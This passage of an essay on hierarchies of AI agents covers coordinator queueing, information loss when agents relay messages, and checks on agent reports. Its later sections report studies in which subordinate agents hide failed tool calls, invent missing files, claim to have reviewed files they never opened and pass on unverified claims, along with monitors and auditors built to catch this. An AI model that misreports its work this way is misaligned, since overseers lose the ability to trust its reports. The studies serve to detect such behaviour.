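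It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI agents. A coordinator has no salary or promotion to protect, so Downs's explanation doesn't transfer directly, although training could produce a similar preference for good news. Williamson's argument transfers more easily, because he expected information to be lost even among people who share the same goals. He cited Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people redrew it in turn, each copying the previous version. Bartlett's subjects could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important even when they had not, and a coordinator's assurance that its summary is complete may be just as unreliable.

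To counter distortion, Downs recommended giving top officials redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle levels. He thought these looked inefficient but were necessary, because without them the top officials cannot check how much the official channel distorts information. In a hierarchy of agents, this could mean letting the top agent read a sample of the subordinates' records. A small sample takes little attention and gives an estimate of what the coordinator leaves out.

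Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives a more favourable account of hierarchy. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass up only those they can't solve. The specialists above them spend their scarce time on the rare, hard cases, and the firm doesn't have to teach everyone everything. The layer's job is to settle problems, so an easy case needs no report. If a coordinator settles 80% of the problems it receives, and the top agent settles 80% of the rest, only 4% reach a person.

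This is close to what Scarab's designers hope for with "Hierarchy Before Human". It assumes that workers know when a problem is beyond them, which is a natural assumption in Garicano's setting but a doubtful one for language models. A coordinator that wrongly believes Thursday's move explains the smaller file will treat the case as easy and close it. An operator can't detect such mistakes from the 4% figure or from Scarab's interrupt rate.

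### An overloaded coordinator as a queue

A coordinator's own attention is limited too. Suppose it takes one minute on average to handle a message, so that it can handle 60 an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a message's arrival to the end of its handling, in hours, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates per hour.

| Messages arriving per hour | Average time to handle one, including the wait |
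|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |

Going from 50 to 55 arrivals an hour increases the work by 10% but doubles the delay. Above 60, the backlog grows without limit. At 70, it grows by about ten messages an hour, so after eight hours a new message has about 80 ahead of it.

The formula assumes that messages arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. The coordinator handles one message at a time in order of arrival, and the queue has unlimited room. The averages apply only after the queue has been running for a while.

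Real coordinators' delays can be shorter or longer than these. If every message took exactly one minute, the delays would fall to 3.5 minutes for 50 arrivals an hour and 6.5 minutes for 55. But a coordinator often starts several subordinates together, and they may well finish together, so their messages would arrive in bursts and wait longer. A crowded context could also slow the coordinator down. If its capacity fell from 60 to 52 messages an hour, the delay at 50 arrivals an hour would rise from six minutes to 30.

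Delay can cause a wrongful stop even when the coordinator would have passed the message. Suppose the warning about the backup arrives ten minutes before the erasure. In the basic model, the coordinator finishes with it too late 19% of the time at 50 arrivals an hour and 43% at 55. Handling urgent messages first would help, but the coordinator can't tell which are urgent until it reads them, so it has to rely on the subordinate's label. The subordinate may be the agent least able to judge urgency.

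Reports to an AI coordinator may not form a queue. If the software adds all the waiting reports to the coordinator's context at once, the coordinator can answer promptly but judge them less well. Overload then leads to more misses and wrongful stops instead of longer delays, and an operator who watches only response times won't notice. Queueing theory treats the quality of the work as fixed, so experiments on overloaded coordinators are needed to measure how far judgement declines.

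A layer of coordinators can shorten the queue above it. Suppose three coordinators each receive 50 messages an hour and the top agent can handle 60. If all 150 messages went directly to the top agent, its backlog would grow by 90 an hour. If each coordinator passes on only 15, the top agent receives 45 an hour, and each message spends an average of four minutes there, including waiting time. An important message then takes about ten minutes to get through both levels, which is slow for an alarm but much faster than joining the growing backlog.

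## Experiments on relaying: what survives being passed on

In a relay experiment, researchers pass a text along a line of agents and measure how much of it reaches the end. Usually each agent sees only the previous agent's message. Reported losses range from almost nothing after six handoffs to two-thirds of the details after a hundred. Much of this difference probably comes from what the researchers told the agents to do with the message.

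### Copying a brief through six agents

Zeng tested whether the format of a message affects how well it survives being passed on. A program wrote short briefs about software migrations, technical incidents and deliveries, each containing twelve facts, such as who owns a job, how many days remain, or which step is forbidden. The program invented the facts, so no model could fill in a missing one from general knowledge.

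The first agent read the brief and restated it in a set format. Each later agent saw only the previous message and had to restate the complete brief in the same format, for six handoffs in all. After each handoff, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the current message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. Recall is the share of correct answers.

Two of the five formats were prose, one with an added instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The other three were a list of labelled values, a list of triples (each with a subject, a relation and an object), and JSON, a common data format, with six fixed headings.

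With a strong relay, DeepSeek-v4-flash, recall after six handoffs was at least 0.973 in every format. Prose with the precision instruction reached 1.000 and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. Most of the loss occurred at the first handoff, when the agent converted the brief into the required format. Only free prose kept losing facts after that, at a total of 0.4 percentage points over the other five handoffs.

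The weak relay was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small enough to run on a home computer. Its recall after six handoffs was between 0.61 and 0.82:

| Format | Recall after one handoff | Recall after six |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JSON with fixed headings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Labelled values | 0.77 | 0.62 |
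| Triples | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Free prose lost almost 22 percentage points between the first handoff and the sixth. The small model had trouble fitting a brief into JSON but lost little more in later handoffs. Zeng attributes this to fixed headings, which give each fact a stable place, although the model's familiarity with JSON could also explain it. Checking only the messages' format would have missed the damage, because 99% of the weak relay's JSON messages were valid.

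The choice of format therefore matters most when a designer uses a small model as the coordinator to save money. The experiment doesn't show how small is too small, because the two relays also differed in model family and equipment.

Zeng also gave the strong relay extra work. Each agent had to name the most time-critical element in the brief and explain the choice before reissuing the brief, and a program removed this analysis before forwarding the message. The agents wrote 24% to 53% more text, but any effect on recall was below two percentage points. However, the extra work was only one question about one short brief, and a coordinator with a dozen reports in its context has much more to keep apart. Zeng did not try the extra work on the weak relay, which had more room to get worse.

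Only the weak relay was tested with the planted error. After the third handoff, a program replaced the name of a job's owner with another plausible name, then continued the chain in both its altered and unaltered versions. Three handoffs later, the false name was still present in 83% to 100% of the altered chains, depending on the format. It survived about as often as the true name, which was still present in 86% to 100% of the unaltered chains. The false name did not detectably damage the other eleven facts.

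Zeng concludes that structured messages pass errors on without correcting them, but notes that nothing else in the message implied who the owner was, so no agent could have discovered the error by reading it. A wrong total next to the figures that should add up to it would be a better test of whether a relay notices errors. The result still applies to a coordinator that receives an unsupported claim and can't check it, and the data-processing inequality gives no reason to expect a stronger model to do better in that position.

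### Passing on the important parts

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave each agent a looser instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." They ran 100 chains of 100 handoffs for each text. Every agent was a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash.

One text was an invented news article of 195 words about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 survived all 100 handoffs, and most of the losses came in the first 20. The article shrank to about 50 words. Survival depended strongly on the type of detail:

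| Type of detail | Share surviving 100 handoffs | Handoffs until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organisation | 50% | More than 100 |
| Sums of money, quantities | More than 50% | More than 100 |
| Dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People's names | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims, hedges | Under 25% | 1 |

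A hedge is wording that limits a claim, such as "likely to". Few hierarchies of agents have 100 levels, so the last column is more useful to a designer. Half of the hedges were gone after a single handoff. But the article contained only two hedges, one place and one organisation, so these rates cover only a few phrases in one text.

Ghafouri and Ferrara print an end result that shows the damage more clearly. In the original article, a councilman who voted against the library plan argues that its timeline is unrealistic and its budget likely to grow. He points to an earlier parks project that cost 40% more than planned. After 100 handoffs and a final rewrite for human readers, the library project "faces significant risks", including budget overruns of up to 40%. The councilman is no longer mentioned, and the figure for the parks project has become an estimate for the library project. The rewrite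 also gives the start date as January 2024, a year that appears nowhere in the original.

The rewrite still calls the overruns "potential", which preserves some doubt, but the reader can no longer tell who had the doubt or why. The reader therefore can't discount the prediction as an opponent's or ask whether the parks project is a fair comparison. The report about the backup could lose similar details. If the pattern in the article carries over, the two file sizes would probably reach the administrator, but the fact that no agent had opened the file would be among the first details dropped.

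Chains can also introduce false information. One text was a short post by someone who was moving to Seattle and whose last day at their old job was 15 March. In the printed final version, 15 March is the start date of the new job, and the person wants housing in one of three named areas near a light rail line, although the original doesn't mention housing.

Whether a message survives also depends on what is sent with it. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent four arguments about denser housing through chains, first separately and then together. The environmental argument, which they had classed as weak, kept 34% of its key phrases when sent alone and 14% when sent with the others. In a similar test about a controversial speaker at a university, the free-speech argument, classed as strong, kept 18% when sent alone and 27% when sent with the others. A warning that looks minor may therefore be less likely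 to survive in a long report than in a message of its own, though counting key phrases only roughly measures whether an argument got through.

### How certain the relayed text sounds

In an experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara, relaying made cautious texts sound more certain but, despite the loss of hedges, made overconfident texts sound less certain. They used ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely cautious to absolutely sure, and an AI judge scored the assertiveness of each from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 handoffs they were all close to 4.4.

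This levelling would be a problem for a final recipient who uses tone to judge how far to trust a report, because reports from a subordinate that guessed and one that checked twice would end up sounding much alike.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and showed them either the originals or the final relayed versions. People who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version. Those who read the relayed version also felt less well informed, so they noticed that something was missing.

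More worryingly, readers of the sweetener texts rated the relayed version of a cautious text as more credible than the original, at 4.42 against 3.78 on a seven-point scale. They also rated the relayed version of an overconfident text higher, at 4.31 against 3.42. But both originals were deliberately extreme. In the cautious one, any link with weight was "merely hypothetical", and the overconfident one included the phrase "an irrefutable fact". Readers might well find a plainer version more credible whatever it left out.

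Still, the relayed version of the cautious text made a stronger claim than its source. The original suggested that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere", but the relayed version stated that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. Readers of the relayed version alone could not tell that the claim began as speculation.

The step from the last agent to a human reader caused a separate distortion. An anxious post about a new job was still recognisably anxious in 96% of chains after 100 handoffs between agents, but a single instruction to share it with a human reader cut this to 27%, and 55% of the posts became hopeful. For angry posts the figure fell from 94% to 59%, while for joyful ones it hardly changed. This resembles the preference for good news that Downs expected of officials, and it appeared at the step where a top agent would address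 a person. However, a post about changing jobs is very different from a report of a failed backup, and the same final step made almost no difference to the number of facts left in the library article.

### Copying and selecting

The strong relay in Zeng's experiment lost less than 3% of the facts, while the relay in Ghafouri and Ferrara's lost about two-thirds of the details. Chain length explains only part of the difference, because hedges, quotations and percentages mostly disappeared within three handoffs. The studies also used different models and texts, and neither tested the other's instruction, so we can't tell what caused the rest of the difference.

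The instructions are the most likely explanation. Zeng asked for a complete copy, so every omission was a mistake, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for a selection, so an agent that left out the survey percentages was following its instructions. The collapse that Ao and colleagues measured also fits this explanation if, as Zeng argues, it came from transforming the content.

Zeng's result is good evidence that a strong model can pass on a report intact when a designer asks it to, but weak evidence that it will screen messages well, because screening requires choosing what to leave out. Ghafouri and Ferrara's task is closer to screening, but their agents, unlike most coordinators, hadn't been told what the information was for.

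Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured how much it helps to know what the recipient needs. One agent held a table with a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another agent had the code that a customer was asking about. The messages were limited to 64 tokens in total. When the first agent had to send what it could without knowing the code, a final reader gave the right decision in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent named the code first, the reader was right in all 100. Two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model gave the same figures.

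The advantage disappeared when a program packed the table tightly enough to fit into one message. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first did not help it. Sending everything can also fail. With a table of 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, the bigger Qwen model received the complete table and still got three of 25 answers wrong, though it got all 25 right when it had more room to reason.

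This is a reason to tell the coordinator in a hierarchy what the level above is about to decide, such as whether to go ahead with the erasure at six.

Chu and Shen also compared passing on facts with passing on estimates. One agent saw what a customer had ordered, and the other saw the specifications of a product. When both passed on the facts, a reader decided correctly whether the product met the order in all 60 cases. When each passed on only its own estimate of the probability of a match, and a formula combined the two, the decision was right in 44 cases. The Qwen models' estimates were exactly correct, so they lost accuracy only because they passed on estimates instead of facts. For example, if two types of connector are equally common, an agent that sees only the order has to put the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type the customer wanted.

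A coordinator makes the same kind of substitution if it replaces the two file sizes with "70% likely to be incomplete", a figure that a top agent can't check against the record of Thursday's move.

Some indication of doubt is still better than none. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that is almost undecided between two answers can send the same message as one that is sure. They found that adding a signal of the sender's uncertainty reduced overconfidence in the receiving agent for every model they tested. *LProp* (2026) argues that a confidence score alone is too little, because to revise a decision, a later agent also needs to know which alternatives the earlier agent was unsure between. A short sentence can often give both the doubt and the reason for it, such as "This file is 128 gigabytes smaller than the last one, and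 no agent has opened it."

### Handing over a rule that is not yet clear

The agents in these experiments were given their facts, but those in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) had to work something out before passing it on. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A designer could state all of a game's rules in a 300-character note, and a model that received the note almost always did well.

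Liu compared a single agent that played a game eight times, keeping its whole history, with a chain of eight agents that played once each and received only a note of up to 300 characters from their predecessor. All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth agent, the chain had reached the single agent's level after about two and a half to four games, depending on the model. Between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from its history was lost in the notes.

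To find the cause, Liu took the ten games where each model's loss was largest and changed one condition at a time. For one strong model, gpt-6.1-sol, the average scores in the last four games, out of a maximum of five, were:

| What the playing agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
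| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all the earlier games | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played all the games, so changing agents did not hurt performance. Compressing the record once did hurt performance, but most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. Letting the summary writer see the full record recovered 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for gpt-6-astra, but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, a weaker model.

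Better instructions did not help much. Liu asked writers to mark what they had verified, to revise the old note instead of starting again, or to keep a list of confirmed, rejected and open ideas. A longer note did help, probably because it had room for observations that the writer could not yet explain.

Some rules become visible only over several games. An agent that sees one puzzling event may leave it out of its note, so the next agent can't connect it with one it sees itself. Games that gpt-6.1-sol could work out within two plays showed almost no loss.

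Liu's agents replaced one another in sequence, but a similar loss could easily occur in a hierarchy. Suppose three coordinators each receive one report of a slow disk, and each reasonably closes it as trivial. The disks all belong to the same failing storage unit, but no agent sees the three reports together, so the pattern is lost. Liu's results favour letting the agent that writes the upward summary read the original records, though this takes up some of the attention that the hierarchy was meant to save.

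The notes also give some evidence about whether agents correct errors, because each agent could compare the note it received with its own game. In the notes by the two strongest models, a correct statement was still correct in the next note almost 90% of the time. The next agent corrected a wrong statement in only 16% to 20% of cases and repeated it in 49% to 60%. Wrong statements were rare, making up 4% to 6% of the statements in late notes. An agent's own game may not have contradicted the mistake, so the correction rates probably understate how often agents correct an error when they have evidence against it.

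### When later agents may revise

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains in which later agents could change what they received. Two or three agents wrote in turn about one of ten topics, such as DNA or the Roman Empire. Each later agent saw the original request and all the earlier answers before writing its own. Jamshidi and colleagues split the answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more false or unsupported content. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement.

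In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, also fell a little, from 0.789 to 0.769. Their count of what happened to individual claims at each handoff explains how both could fall:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35% |
| Made a false claim weaker | 19% |
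| Kept a false claim | 21% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7% |
| Deleted a claim | 11% |
| Damaged or removed a true claim | 4% |
| Changed the claim in some other way | 2% |

By revising, the agents thus screened out many errors, but they also wrongly removed some true content.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the models apparently answered in a fixed order in the main runs. The average scores by model exactly match those by position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote the third. Part of the fall could therefore be due to differences between the models.

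A separate comparison of all six orders helps to settle this. The final score was 0.26 to 0.27 when LLaMA-3-70B came last, 0.29 to 0.30 when DeepSeek-V3 did, and 0.33 to 0.34 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first, so reading two earlier drafts lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09, while accuracy stayed near 0.79. Revision does seem to reduce errors, but it accounts for little more than half of the drop in the main runs.

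Some of that benefit may not need a second agent, since a model that revised its own answer scored 0.371. New evidence had a different effect. One agent with retrieved documents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, higher than the three-agent chain, but its hallucination score was worse.

Jamshidi and colleagues' agents corrected many false claims, while the false name in Zeng's briefs almost always survived. Zeng's weak relay was a much smaller model, but the kind of error probably matters too. A model can recognise a mistake about DNA because its training data covers the subject extensively. That data doesn't include who owns a particular job at a particular company. Subordinates mostly report local facts like this, such as a file size or a test result, so a coordinator will often need the underlying record to correct them.

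### Survival and screening

Counting the details that survive treats every detail as worth keeping. In Zeng's experiment, a relay that dropped a trivial number lost as much recall as one that dropped a safety prohibition. Of the 17 details that disappeared from the library article on average, some, such as the day of the announcement, may not have been worth keeping, but others, such as the source of the objection, were. Without labels that separate noise from important content, rates of misses or wrongful stops can't be calculated from these results.

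Most of the relays also had no independent evidence and no duty to reject anything. Zeng's agents had to reissue the complete brief, so omitting a fact would have counted against them. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents could leave things out but had nothing to check them against. Liu's agents had a game of their own, and Jamshidi and colleagues' agents had their general knowledge, but neither group could send a message back or investigate it before passing it on. An agent that repeats a falsehood under these conditions may just be doing the job it was given. To find out whether it would reject the falsehood, researchers would have to tell it to judge the report and give it a way to do so.

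## Experiments on judging reports that may be false

Several experiments suggest that subordinate agents often don't report honestly, especially when the work has gone wrong, which leaves the coordinator with false messages to screen out. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks that they could not complete as asked, then compared each final report with what the agent had done. They call it "upward deception" when a report makes the work look more successful than it was. Their definition doesn't require intent to mislead, and an agent that openly says it guessed counts as honest.

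### Subordinates that hide a failure

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 200 tasks. In each task, an agent had to read a file, or find and download one and then use it. The researchers made the environment fail in five ways.

| What was wrong | What the agent did | Average over models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading files were disabled | Did not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
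| The file lacked the information | Did not report the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was nearby | Silently used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failure | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| | Invented the file | 22.3% | 5% to 42.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report the failure | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |
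| | Invented the file | 45.0% | 0% to 70% |

The agents often logged failures that they left out of their reports. One agent noted that it had found no dose for a drug, then reported a specific dose. In the worst runs, an agent wrote a document, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as though it had come from the web. Such fabrication is especially hard for a coordinator to detect, because checking that the file exists would not expose it.

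The wording of the task strongly affected how often models reported failures. Many tasks demanded a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that demand for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problem cut the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. A coordinator that asks for uniform reports may therefore be discouraging agents from admitting failures. A format with a field for problems might avoid this, though Guo and colleagues did not test one. *DecepEval* (2026) also found more deception when the brief applied pressure, in all three kinds of task it used.

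The models in Guo and colleagues' experiment are now old, and every task was sabotaged. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on feasible tasks. Agents had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files.

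Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The scenarios were deliberately demanding, so these rates shouldn't be read as typical of all work.

Smyth and colleagues also compared runs in which six of the models had to delegate with runs in which they were forbidden to. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A coordinator wrote those reports from its subordinates' work, and the figures don't show whether the subordinates hid the gap or the coordinator left it out of the report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic found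 that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

False reports are common in ordinary work too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Such claims often accompany genuine work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place. A coordinator that saw the 225 passing tests would have had good reason to believe the report.

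Good news seems to deserve more suspicion than bad news. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents, found that records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion. These numbers are small, and an agent's admission of its own failure is different from a warning about something else, such as the backup file's size, which could easily be honest but wrong.

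### Four scouts, one of which lies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a model notices that one of its sources is lying. A listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. All its information comes from four scripted scouts. Each scout reports on part of the world, such as traffic speed on certain routes, and their parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decisions. The listener is never told that a source might be unreliable, but it can work this out because a lie will sooner or later contradict an honest report.

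Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts.

Suppose the listener knows that traffic on the south road moves at 50 km/h. Scouts A and B report 60 km/h on the north road, while scout C falsely reports 20. Under "Trust everyone", the listener averages the three reports to about 47 km/h and wrongly picks the south road. Under "Learn who lies", the listener drops C's report, gets 60 and picks the north road. It also ignores C from then on, including on roads that no other scout can see, where a lie would otherwise go unnoticed. If only A and C had reported, the listener would have known that one of them was wrong, but not which.

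Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that learns who lies. The models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios Anthropic tried.

These results show how suspicious models become without prompting. A designer could warn the coordinator that reports may be false, which might help the weaker models. The conditions were also favourable, because the honest scouts were accurate and there was only one liar. If two subordinates run on the same model and make the same mistake, the rule would discard the one correct report.

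A more basic difficulty is that hierarchies usually divide work so that subordinates don't overlap. In the backup example, only one agent looked at the file, so no second report could contradict its account. A designer who wants contradictions to expose false reports has to have some of the work done twice. Even then, the coordinator may not act on a contradiction. In the attack study *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coordinators still acted on a risky subordinate's answer in an average of 72% of cases where another subordinate had contradicted it.

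### When the lone dissenter is right

Rejecting whatever most sources contradict is dangerous when one source has information that the others lack. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks. In these tasks, the facts that everyone in a group shares favour a wrong choice, while facts that only individual members hold point to the right one. According to *Consilience* (2026), a review of such studies found that groups of people spent much more time on the facts they shared than on those only one member had.

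Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents. They had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and voted after a discussion. Each model went through 400 episodes:

| Who decided | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| Groups of Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Groups of other Claude models | 17% to 36% |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

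If all four members had voted at random, the better option would have won a clear majority 31% of the time. Most of the groups were therefore close to chance or well below it. A single agent with the same facts almost always chose correctly, so the models could understand the evidence, but the groups failed to combine it.

This can happen because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it, or because the others stay with the apparent consensus after hearing it. The group scores don't show which cause applies. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studied a related problem by asking each agent for a private answer and a public one. As its title states, discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement to themselves.

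It's uncertain how far better models will solve this. Anthropic found that stronger models did better, although even Mythos 5 fell short of the single agent. But *Consilience* reports that neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted the success of 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. The HiddenBench tasks may be harder in one respect. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives the instructions for generating them, which require that the shared facts plus any one private fact still point to the wrong option. An agent therefore can't recognise its own fact as decisive until it hears the others.

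A coordinator is in a slightly different position from a member of these groups, because it can ask each subordinate for its facts and so come close to being the single agent that has them all. Asking only for recommendations would lose much of this advantage, as passing on estimates instead of facts did in Chu and Shen's experiment.

### Why one level of trust cannot fix both errors

In the earlier example of the two roads, A and B report 60 km/h on the north road and C reports 20. This time C is honest. It passed after A and B and saw a crash that now blocks the road. The listener should now believe C, even though the three reports are the same as before.

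Suppose the listener meets 100 disagreements like this. In 80 the lone scout is lying, and in 20 it has important news. If nothing in the reports distinguishes the two cases, the listener can only choose how often to believe the lone scout:

| How often it believes the lone scout | False reports accepted | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20 |
| Half the time | 40 | 10 |
| Always | 80 | 0 |

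More suspicion therefore reduces misses but increases wrongful stops. A middle setting isn't the best compromise, because each step towards more trust lets in four false reports for every true one it saves. Always believing the lone scout is best if rejecting a true report does more than four times as much harm as accepting a false one, and never believing it is best if rejecting a true report does less than four times as much.

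Anthropic also concludes from its two experiments that turning "a simple dial" to fix one failure makes the other worse. It points out that human institutions make trust conditional. A court, for example, discounts testimony from people with an interest in the case but still protects a lone witness.

However, the trade-off is strict only when the listener cannot tell the cases apart. A change in its general level of trust could not explain why Mythos 5 did best in both experiments. If the listener in the example asks each scout when it passed, C's later time gives the listener a reason to believe the report of a crash. A recent photograph of the road would be better evidence, because a scout can also lie about the time.

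### Plausible reports and checked reports

A coordinator can judge a report with a plausibility check or an evidence check. In a plausibility check, it considers whether the report makes sense given the information it already has. In an evidence check, it examines the file, log or test that the report describes. Plausibility checks take little effort, but they can miss false reports because many of those are plausible.

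Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on tasks with files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail in 2,100 runs. In 17.3% of these, the agent presented a made-up or wrong answer as fact. In an early version of their safeguard, a second, stronger model simply judged whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones, so it did little to separate false reports from true ones.

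The later version relied mainly on evidence. A program checked whether the main figures in the answer appeared in any tool's output, and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. The second model checked only whether the answer addressed the question, and advised the agent when an error occurred during the work. With this safeguard, fabricated answers fell to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from the advice. A rejected answer went back to the agent for one revision, so wrongly rejecting an answer did much less harm than stopping it outright would have.

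The safeguard was much less effective when a tool had returned only part of the data, with fabrication falling only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one such run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. The sum was right for those rows, so checking it against the agent's own record would find nothing wrong. When the subordinate's evidence has a gap, a check against that evidence can miss it, and then only going back to the source will reveal it. In the backup example, that means attempting a trial restore rather than reading the log of the subordinate's check.

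In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) directly compared judging with and without evidence, though they tested auditors instead of coordinators. They took 50 claims from the final report of an AI research system and altered 25 to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. An auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, then had to find the altered claims. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the auditor finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms.

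The auditor scored 0.965 with the system's full records and 0.268 with the report alone. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the false ones. This would be expected if inflated figures look as reasonable as true ones. However, planted errors may be easier to find in the records than an agent's own mistakes, because the agent may have recorded its mistakes as facts.

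People benefited as well. Queen and colleagues asked eight reviewers to find planted errors in a research paper within an hour. Reviewers who had only the paper and the code found 0.25 errors on average, while those who could also question an audit agent with access to the full records found 3.5.

How the records were organised also mattered. When the auditor checked a different research system, it missed in three of six attempts that a figure had been inflated from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the data summary only pointed to another file that held the true value. A coordinator that receives a subordinate's complete log may therefore have the evidence in its context and still not find it.

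In an older set of tests, Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to read complete records of customer-service work and identify cases where an agent had falsely claimed success. Scores measured how often a model rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.64 under any instructions, even with the full specification of the task. The models gave too much weight to confident closing messages such as "your refund has been processed". Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the top score of 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message, but scored 0.58 when it was included.

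The judges in Advani's tests included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far behind current models, so newer ones would probably do better. But instructions still matter with a recent model. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and work records with two different sets of instructions. One simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The other told it to compare each claim in the report with the records and look for known kinds of error.

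| Instructions | False or unsupported claims missed | Sound claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40% | 4.2% |
| Claim-by-claim check | 13% | 2.2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a change in the level of trust alone could not have achieved. A strict demand for evidence can still cause false alarms. In one, the checker rejected a statement that installing some software had created a certain file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent had not confirmed that the file was there.

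Checking evidence also takes attention. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, while the agents it watched took about 11 steps. A coordinator with ten subordinates could not supervise them all that closely without becoming a bottleneck, so it would have to choose which reports to check and how thoroughly. In the backup example, comparing the missing 128 gigabytes with the size of Thursday's move takes one subtraction. A trial restore takes much longer, but it is worth doing when the next step is to erase the only other copy.

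## Experiments comparing hierarchies with other team structures

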